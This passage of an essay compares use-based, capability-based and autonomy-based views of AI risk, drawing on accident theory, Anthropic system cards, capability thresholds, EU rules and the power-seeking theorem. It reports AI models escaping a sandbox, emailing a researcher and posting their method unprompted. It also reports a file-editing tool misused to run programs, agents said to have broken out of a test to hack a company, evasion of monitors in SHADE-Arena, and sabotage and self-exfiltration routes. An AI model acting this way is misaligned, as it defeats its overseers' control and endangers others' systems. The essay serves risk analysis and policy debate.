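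Another of their examples partly undermines their confidence in deployers. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal tests. In practice it missed two thirds of cases, in part because the developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. As their view would predict, a fairly simple model was dangerous because of how it was used. However, the hospitals chose to use it that way before anyone had shown that it worked there.

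A "use" also has to be narrower than an industry. In hiring, for example, one program may reject applicants while another only turns paper CVs into text. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to rules that label a whole domain high-risk. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem by exempting some narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk label.

### Accidents as a property of the system

The idea that danger depends on the surrounding system is much older than modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous technology. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little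 time to stop it.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a muddled timetable. A railway is tightly coupled, but its staff can follow what is happening. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine into an accident that the operators don't understand as it happens. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the design of the system.

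On this theory, a better component does not necessarily make a system safer. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the theory to AI and gives an example from control engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which keep updating their estimates of how a machine behaves. During long steady periods, such a controller received too little varied data, so its estimates drifted until the machine suddenly began to oscillate, for no reason an operator could see. The oscillation supplied fresh data, the estimates recovered and the machine became stable again. Designers could not find this fault by testing the controller alone, which supports Perrow, but a simpler controller would not have had the fault.

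A rival school, high reliability theory, studies organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. Its proponents attribute this record to redundancy, constant training and a culture that lets front-line staff make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy adopt an account that reconciles the two theories, in which organisations start out careful, drift away from their procedures while nothing goes wrong, and are then unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination. The risk can therefore grow for years while the technology stays the same.

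Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system. Her accident model, STAMP, includes the machine and the operators, managers and regulators who give instructions and receive feedback. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if every component works as designed. For example, opening a dam gate is right during a flood, but the same command could kill people swimming below, even if the motor carries it out perfectly.

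*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the model and its hazard analysis to AI, to help the people responsible for an AI system find what could cause them to lose control of it. Similarly, *Engineering a safer world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes loss of control as a process more than a single moment. By the time an agent does something nobody can stop, a manager may have cut the monitoring budget and an engineer may have lent the agent an administrator's password.

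Capability still matters in Leveson's approach, because an analyst who models an AI system as one of the controllers has to know what it can do. Her work supports the claim that nobody can judge a model's safety in isolation, which is weaker than the claim that only its use matters.

### Scoring the system around the AI

Williams and Yampolskiy turn these theories into a scoring method. The analyst rates how easily people could intervene, then lists everything the AI can affect and rates each of these "targets". The right-hand column below gives their scores for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users soon manipulated Tay into producing hate speech.

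| Property | How the analyst rates it | Tay |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay before an output takes effect | Seconds, minutes, hours and so on | Seconds |
| Observability | 0 (black box) to 5 | 1 |
| Human attention | Time spent monitoring, or time between checks | Minutes |
| Correctability | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | 2 |
| Maximum damage | The worst a human adversary could do with the AI's controls | Loss of reputation |
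| Coupling | Low to high | High |
| Complexity of interactions | Linear to complex | Complex |
| Energy level | Low to high | Low |
| Knowledge gap (how far use of the technology exceeds understanding of it) | Low to high | Medium |

Tay gets the worst grade for accident risk, "catastrophic", because of its high coupling and complex interactions, but the mildest grade for damage to others, because of its low energy and medium knowledge gap. A fault could easily get out of control on a social network, but it was unlikely to physically hurt anyone. The correctability score looks too low, because Microsoft took Tay offline with no practical downside. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that a person should have checked every tweet before it was posted. Tay was weak by current standards, but it caused a scandal because it could publish instantly to an audience that wanted to corrupt it.

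The entry for maximum damage is the most purely use-based part of the method, because the analyst imagines a malicious person controlling the system. The estimate therefore depends on the AI's access and not on its skill. It can still be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a Roomba robot vacuum's movements at about $200, but added a footnote about a similar robot that caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. The estimate could also be too low for a very capable system, because a superhuman AI might do more damage than a person could with the same access.

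They therefore score the AI itself as well, from 0 to 3, on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and how human it seems. If any score is 2 or higher, they recommend standard cybersecurity measures, as if the AI were a weak human adversary, along with staff education and an ethics board. Tay scored 2 for autonomy, so it would have needed all of these. If any score may reach 3, they also recommend cutting the system off from outside networks and consulting safety experts. Their framework therefore depends only partly on use, because the AI's own properties can be enough to require safeguards.

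### A dam gate and a letter

The case for looking at use first is clearest when a weak model has a dangerous job and a strong one has a harmless job. Suppose the weak model decides when to open a dam gate, and the strong model drafts letters that an employee reads before sending. The weak model gets 1% of its decisions wrong and the strong one 0.1%.

The dam needs 1,000 decisions a year. Staff catch half of the mistakes in time, and each of the others causes $200,000 of damage. The office sends 10,000 letters a year. The employee misses a tenth of the mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $500. With these invented figures, the expected harm per year is as follows.

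| | Opens the dam gate | Drafts the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Strong model | $100,000 | $500 |

The weak model at the dam does 2,000 times as much expected harm as the strong model in the office. A factor of 200 comes from the job and a factor of ten from the model. A regulator who looked only at test scores would worry more about the strong model's letters than about the weak model at the dam.

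The dam's owner could also improve safety without changing the AI. If a mechanical stop kept the gate from opening more than a tenth of the way, and the damage fell in proportion, the stop would help as much as the better model. Perrow classed dams with railways as tightly coupled but simple to understand, so the danger here comes mostly from the force and speed of the water.

The calculation assumes that each model is used only for its current job and that the employee only wants letters. If the employee asks the strong model for a working computer virus and then releases it, the damage could far exceed $500, even though the model only wrote text.

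### Models without a fixed job

A general-purpose model has no specific use when its developer releases it. One customer may use it to write letters and another may connect it to a dam. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can know all the uses in advance, and they conclude that developers should not carry responsibilities that depend on a particular deployment. Critics can draw the opposite conclusion, because nobody can assess the risk of unknown uses before release, and some users will ignore the rules.

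Critics also doubt that a very capable system will stay within its assigned use. Brianna Rosen, who directs a cyber policy programme at Oxford, says in Cybernews' *AI revolution fears grow as Oxford expert challenges hype* (2026) that experts still disagree on whether anyone can make AI agents reliably follow human intent. She warns that comparisons with past technologies create a false sense of security. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong essay, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life.

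Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop* (2026), relays an argument by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch that AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes useful. This is a more specific problem for the expectation that systems must earn trust before they get power. To replace a worker, a system has to be right nearly every time, but to be a serious hacking threat, it may only need to succeed half the time. With a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of breaking in at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of getting ten payrolls in a row right. An employer would rightly reject it for the payroll job, but that would not reduce the hacking risk.

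Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Employers could then see which jobs a system is ready for. The measurements would be less reassuring about harms that need only one success, since an unreliable system could still cause them.

Supporters of the use-based view reply that a model without a fixed job still cannot open a dam gate until someone connects it to the gate. The dam's operator can restrict which commands the model can send, and a regulator can require every dam operator to do this without knowing which model they will choose or what else it can do. Attackers don't follow such rules, so defences against them have to protect the target, as email filters do.

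In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. Thompson argues that AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, which may justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions burden companies that have not caused the harm and deprive the public of useful tools. They also think the restrictions would soon fail, because AI has no equivalent of the scarce enriched uranium that nuclear controls rely on, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

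They concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. They also see some value in evaluations before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. Those evaluations measure capability, so capability has at least a modest role even in their policy.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

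Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

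They still maintain that known methods of control, meaning safeguards outside the model rather than changes to it, would have prevented the attack. They expect extra investment in control to bring more benefit than extra investment in alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think the incidents support their expectation that warnings will come gradually, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The incidents are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because people mostly hear about agents that hide their traces badly.

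The first admission is fairly easy to reconcile with the use-based view, because a test is also a use, and a developer who gives an agent tools during a test is acting as a deployer. Their statement that control has to keep pace with capability is a bigger concession. If so, restrictions that contain this year's model may not contain next year's, even in the same job with the same permissions. The dam operator would then have to know how capable the new model is before deciding whether the old restrictions are enough.

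Researchers could test whether this matters much in practice by giving a weak and a strong model the same job, permissions and monitoring, and counting how often each acts outside the job. If the numbers are similar, or the same inexpensive restrictions stop both models, companies can keep setting limits by use. If the strong model acts outside the job more often, or costs far more to contain, the limits must depend on capability too. Investigations of real incidents could also show whether the system had more access than its job required or escaped limits that a competent engineer would have approved. For misuse, the answer depends on whether successful attacks become more common once attackers and defenders both have the better model.

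## The view that capability itself raises risk

Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that control has to keep pace with capability. Others go further and argue that a more capable model can pose more risk even if it is also better behaved. Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 about its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually skilled at breaking into software. It called the model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, meaning risk from the model's own misconduct.

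### Three ways capability adds risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains the apparent contradiction by comparing two mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and that guide can reach the most dangerous places. Anthropic gives three reasons why the same is true of AI models.

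First, a more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known bugs in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later test, although the test left out some of the browser's usual protections. If both models wrongly tried to break into a system, Mythos Preview would be much more likely to succeed.

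The second is that a more capable model often finds methods its users would not have thought of, which makes casual supervision harder. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It found a way onto the internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version had a tool meant only for editing files, and used it to run programs by writing to the command line's input. An engineer who approved the editing tool would probably not have realised that it could also run programs.

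The third is that people give a capable model more permissions and check it less. Anthropic's staff did this with Mythos Preview after seeing how reliable it was.

Only the third reason depends on a change in how people use the model. A company can keep a more capable model out of riskier situations by refusing to widen its permissions, so supporters of the use-based view can accept this reason and blame the company for widening them. The first two reasons are harder to reconcile with their view, because they apply even if the company replaces the model with a more capable one and changes nothing else.

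Anthropic's evidence for the argument is suggestive but incomplete. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model, and no severe ones with the final version. The early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, so better average behaviour did not prevent serious incidents. But staff also used them more widely than Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not give incident counts for the two models in the same work, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from capability and how much from wider use.

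### How Anthropic reached "very low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers only harmful actions that a model takes on its own inside an organisation, and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

Anthropic asks how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. It applies these questions to six routes to disaster:

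- doing persistently poor work on safety research;
- sabotaging a few important safety experiments;
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit;
- tampering with the training data of later models;
- copying itself to an outside computer and operating there;
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

For each route, Anthropic lists factors that reduce the risk and grades their strength. Of the 21 grades, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none are "strong". Several mediocre safeguards together can still make a disaster unlikely, because all of them would have to fail for it to happen. But a more capable model may be better at getting past several safeguards at once.

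Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting sabotage in a given year, monitoring misses 20% of attempts, and human review misses 20% of what remains. The chance of successful sabotage is 0.04%. A new model is half as likely to make the attempt, but its greater skill doubles the share that each safeguard misses. With these invented figures, the chance of successful sabotage doubles to 0.5% × 40% × 40%, or 0.08%, even though the new model is less likely to attempt it.

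Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at evading monitoring. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in cases with long written reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. The rate is still low, but the test may be harder than real sabotage in one respect, because the prompt contains the secret that the model must avoid mentioning.

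Greater reliability can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic's staff do not yet trust Claude with any critical part of research without human review, and Anthropic counts this as protection against sabotaged research. It expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and staff trust them more. It also says that it cannot rule out any of the six routes through limited permissions alone, because Mythos Preview already has the opportunity to do most of what they involve.

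Anthropic concludes that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier still, so safeguards have to improve faster than before. But not every improvement raises every risk. Although Mythos Preview was better at biology than its predecessors, Anthropic judged the overall risk from chemical and biological weapons to be much the same. The model was very good at bringing together published knowledge but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

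### The rating in later models

Anthropic (2025) first tried this kind of report on Claude Opus 4, with an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The later ratings are all worded similarly.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
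| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both graded "very low" in the table, even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview riskier. Since Anthropic attaches no probabilities to its grades, an outsider can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, or how close it is to the next grade.

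Small differences in wording can also mislead. The summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave their alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) later corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed assessment, so the apparent change was an editing mistake. In a separate category, help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" in April and "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5. The second wording sounds worse, but Anthropic refers to its latest Risk Report for the reasons in both cases and does not mention a change of grade.

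The scope of the alignment rating has changed somewhat. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered actions that contribute to later "catastrophic" outcomes. For Mythos Preview, it considered "significantly harmful" outcomes, presumably a broader class. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) called the threat "sabotage", while later documents refer to misalignment. The April analysis also left out harm through outside customers, because so few of them had Mythos Preview. That reason did not apply to Fable 5, which is a general-access model. Anthropic updated the analysis for Fable 5 and kept the rating.

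Anthropic used the same basic method for Opus 5 but did less new analysis. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model argues, mostly by comparison, that the risk should be no higher because Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, its tendencies are no more worrying, and its ability to act covertly gives no new cause for doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 likewise notes that the model does not extend the range of capabilities of the company's models.

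This saves work, but any error in the original assessment carries over to later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for doing the same with Opus 4.8, a model it released between Mythos Preview and Opus 5. The essay argues that the "very low" verdict is more reassuring than the evidence justifies, partly because the behavioural tests may not measure what they are meant to and partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

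### Capability thresholds

If capability can raise risk by itself, developers need to know when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. A capability threshold marks that point. The idea was strongly influenced by *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes. They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, deception and help with acquiring weapons, and separately for the tendency to use such capabilities to cause harm. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming it were misused or misaligned.

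Under this assumption, the first stage of the assessment leaves out the user's intentions and the model's propensities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would fail this stage even if it had refused every such request so far. Refusals would count later, when the developer judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

Setting a limit on risk directly would be more logical. A company could say, for example, that its model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung agree that risk thresholds are more principled, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable for decisions. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability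 thresholds. To apply the cyberattack limit, a company would have to predict how many criminals would try the model, how good their targets' defences would be and how well the criminals would have done without the model. To apply a capability threshold, it mainly has to find out whether the model can carry out a certain kind of attack.

The three best-known company frameworks all use such thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without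 precautions. Google DeepMind tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, so that it has time to prepare.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds of the same kind, which the company applied as follows in 2026.

| Threshold | Ability in question | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 1 | Causing serious harm through misaligned actions in important, trusted work | Applies | Applies |
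| Autonomy 2 | Automating or greatly speeding up research in sensitive fields, including AI | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| CB-1 | Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Uncertain; safeguards in place | Uncertain; treated as crossed |
| CB-2 | Providing the help needed for novel weapons | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Autonomy 1 is partly a threshold for use, since it depends on how much people rely on the system and what it can access. The first two versions of Anthropic's policy assigned each model to an "AI Safety Level" with matching precautions. Since adopting version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic has continued to report which thresholds a model has crossed but has put more weight on its judgement of the overall risk. Koessler and colleagues expected direct risk estimates to become more important as they became more reliable. Anthropic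 has given these estimates a larger role even though it admits that its judgements depend increasingly on subjective evidence.

One reason is that many of the tests are now too easy for the models. Anthropic used to give models a set of AI research tasks and treat failure as proof that they could not automate its research. Opus 5 beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks. This does not prove that it can replace a researcher, but the tests can no longer rule that out. Anthropic now relies largely on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress.

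The definition of a threshold can also change. In April, CB-2 meant that a model could "significantly help" skilled groups develop weapons far deadlier than past pandemics. Read literally, that included models that only made such groups more productive in general, so Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording. By July, a model crossed the threshold only if it could replace one of the few experts who know how to develop such weapons. Anthropic says it had meant something like this from the start, and the new definition is clearer. But the revision also shows that the developer can change the standard while testing the models it applies to.

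### What the thresholds trigger: the case of cyberattacks

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Both criteria concern what the model can do with suitable tools, regardless of whether anyone has used it to attack a real target or is likely to.

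The designation therefore triggers duties before any harm has occurred. The most important is to have safeguards during development, because OpenAI's staff and training systems work with such a model long before any customer does. The "Critical" rule requires the developer to protect the model, and protect others from it, as soon as it has the ability, even if it is still on the developer's own computers and, in the use-based view, has not yet been given a dangerous job.

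Anthropic's handling of Opus 5 shows in more detail how a measured ability can lead to safeguards. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and must develop an attack on it. The test records up to 16 stages of progress, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic switches off its safety measures for the test to see what the model can do without them.

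| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 132 |
| Opus 5 | 99 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 often made partial progress on attacks but almost never finished one. Because Opus 5 came much closer to Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it nearly the same protections as Fable 5. A program screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Customers can look for flaws in source code, which helps them fix their own software, but only those Anthropic has approved as defenders can look for flaws in finished programs, a method more common among attackers.

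The test score determined how strict the safeguards had to be, and the likely use determined which requests to block. A rule based only on capability would have treated a bank checking its own code the same as a criminal examining someone else's. If the safeguards had depended only on use, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would have had the same ones for the same job, even though only one of them could complete these attacks.

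Anthropic also bases some decisions on capability outside its formal thresholds. It kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's cyber skills, and gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act makes capability a legal criterion for the risk of general-purpose models, although its list of high-risk systems is based on use. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering.

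Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. A common approximation for language models is:

**training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit.

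A regulator can check a model's training compute before the model is used, and developers can predict it before they start training. But training on two trillion more tokens is unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. Compute is also a poor guide to the quality of the data, and a small model can learn a great deal from the outputs of a larger one. The EU AI Act therefore allows a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

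For that decision, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
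- the number of registered end users.

Capability is only part of this test. The last two criteria concern how widely people use the model, and the criterion on evaluations includes access to tools. A moderately capable model with a huge number of users could qualify when a slightly more capable one with few users would not.

The code of practice that helps developers comply with these rules distinguishes capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances include the amount of human oversight and the way the developer releases the model. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software would count as a capability, its habit of working around obstacles as a propensity, and its release only to selected partners as an affordance. The compute limit determines which developers have to carry out this analysis, and the code requires them to consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

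### The power-seeking theorem

Anthropic argues from observed behaviour. A more theoretical argument is that very capable agents would tend to gain and keep power whatever their goals, because power is useful for almost anything. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy achieves the agent's goal as well as possible.

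For example, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with a red, a green and a blue door. Each door leads to a different place, where the agent stays forever. The agent is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up.

There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst. "Off" ranks first in six, so the optimal policy switches the agent off in those cases and enters the room in the other 18. With 99 doors instead of three, it would enter the room for 99% of possible rankings. This doesn't require the agent to have any special wish to survive, because most goals are best met by an outcome on the other side of the room.

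The general proof uses the same symmetry. If a goal makes "off" the best outcome, one can swap its score with that of any of the three doors and get a goal that makes the agent enter the room. So each goal that favours switching off corresponds to three that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues show that similar swaps exist in many environments where one choice leaves more final outcomes open than another. They define the power of a situation roughly as follows:

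**power = average, over possible goals, of the best result the agent can still achieve**

If each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score after shutdown is 1/2. In the room, the agent can choose the best of three outcomes, which raises the average to 3/4, so the agent has more power there.

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, knows how its environment works, can see the environment's current state, and has a goal that assigns scores to states of the world. It also assumes that goals are equally plausible when they differ only by such swaps. Critics object to several of these assumptions.

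Developers do not choose goals at random, and if they successfully train an agent to value switching off on request, the other 18 rankings are irrelevant. The count also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If there were 100 ways to be off and three doors, most rankings would favour switching off.

Trained systems also may not pursue goals of this kind. Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system's habits during training and does not necessarily become the system's goal. Real systems are not optimal either, although he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result that year to many non-optimal decision-makers. An agent can also keep its options open without taking power from people, as a student does by choosing a broad degree. The argument becomes alarming only if the agent keeps its options open by taking options away from other people, for instance because it needs their computers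 or has to stop them from switching it off.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish how likely a particular AI system is to seek power, but it gives a reason to check what the system has learned to value. Its connection with capability is indirect. A weak agent may be unable to find or use the extra options, so they are worth less to it than to a stronger agent that can.

Anthropic ran a check of this sort for Mythos Preview. An early version of the model scored each training environment from 0 to 100 on how much it might reward power-seeking. None scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5 and found nothing worrying, and they also reviewed by hand the 0.3% that the model had failed to assess. This is some evidence that the training did not favour power-seeking, but it relies heavily on the judgement of an early version of the same model. Anthropic also acknowledges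 that a model could learn harmless ways of gaining resources in training and later apply the same strategy harmfully.

### Test results and abilities that nobody can take back

Supporters of the use-based view can object to all these thresholds on the grounds that a model's ability in a test is not the same as its danger in the world. The tests of Mythos Preview partly support this. It was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the outside testers' simulated networks lacked many common defences, and the model failed in a separate simulation of industrial control systems. Real attackers would also have to choose a target, avoid the police and make use of what they stole.

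Opus 5 is an even clearer example. It did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. In one run, Opus 5 gave up part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In another, it produced nothing because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference between the models, but they show that a model can do well on tests and still fall far short of finishing a project.

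Tests can also understate what a model will be able to do after release. Mythos Preview kept improving in the cyber tests up to the limit on how much text it could process, so a user with a larger budget would probably get better results. Users may also give it better tools or find ways around its refusals. Anthropic reviewed an early version for 24 hours before allowing its staff to use it widely, and still did not realise how risky the model's behaviour could be on computers with network access.

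Supporters of capability thresholds worry most about decisions that developers cannot reverse. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model even if the company changes its mind. Theft of the weights has the same effect. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model or tighten its filters, but it cannot take back an attack program that someone has already made with the model.

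This asymmetry favours caution when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a company cannot tell whether a model would help amateurs make a dangerous virus. If it holds the model back for three months and the model turns out to be safe in this respect, the company has lost three months of sales and its customers three months of use. If it publishes the weights and the danger is real, it cannot add safeguards to every copy afterwards. The argument is much weaker for small harms, and for models that the company can withdraw before much damage occurs.

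Delaying a capable model has a downside for safety too, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders find and repair flaws. Limited release, as with Mythos Preview, gives some defenders a head start while keeping the model away from most attackers. How much this helps depends on how long rivals take to build a similar model and whether defenders can make their repairs in that time.

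## The view that autonomy is what should be limited

Withholding a capable model from the public denies most people its benefits, so some researchers would rather let people use capable models and limit how much the models decide alone. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the firmest position. It argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control to an AI agent, and that developers should not build agents that leave people with no control.

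### Ceding control step by step

Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face grade agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. The last column of the table applies their scale to the IT agent.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control | The IT agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Summarises a request for an engineer |
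| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | How each path works | Sends a request to the password or hardware queue |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools do | Picks the reset tool and fills in a name |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which tools exist | Tries one tool after another until the login works |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs its own repair program |

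The top level, where an agent can write its own code, matters most to their argument. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can leave out anything too dangerous, such as a tool that deletes backups. An agent at the top level could create that tool itself.

Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values, drawing on research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. On accuracy, they argue that autonomy amplifies the mistakes a model already makes, because later steps build on earlier ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a 20-step job has an 18% chance of at least one. A person who sees only the result may have to untangle many mistakes, which they could have avoided by checking every step and stopping the job at the first one.

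On safety, they worry that actions that are harmless separately can combine to cause harm. An agent that operates a computer through the ordinary screen also has the same control as its user, so it may delete files or buy things without setting off an alarm. On security, they warn that an attacker can hijack an agent and make it send out confidential data. Developers can block outside communication at the lower levels, but an agent that writes code may open a route they did not foresee.

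The analysis also finds that more autonomous agents can save time and give more relevant help, as long as they are accurate. However, Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. For comparison, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing several warning systems.

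The false alarm is good evidence for keeping a human check on decisions that could start a war, but much weaker evidence that risk rises at every step of the scale. Mitchell and colleagues did not count how often agents at each level cause harm, and a human check can add risk, as the black-ice driver showed. Their analysis better supports the narrower claim that each step makes new kinds of failure possible.

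The paper also gives two different definitions of full autonomy. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table it only has to write and run new code. A coding agent that tests its own program in a secure sandbox is fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the text's. A ban based on the table would therefore cover many ordinary coding agents, while a ban based on the text would cover only those that can get past the limits people set.

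### Levels named after people's roles

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. To show that developers can choose the level, they keep the model, its tools, the computer and the request the same at all five levels. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

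- **Level 1, operator:** The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
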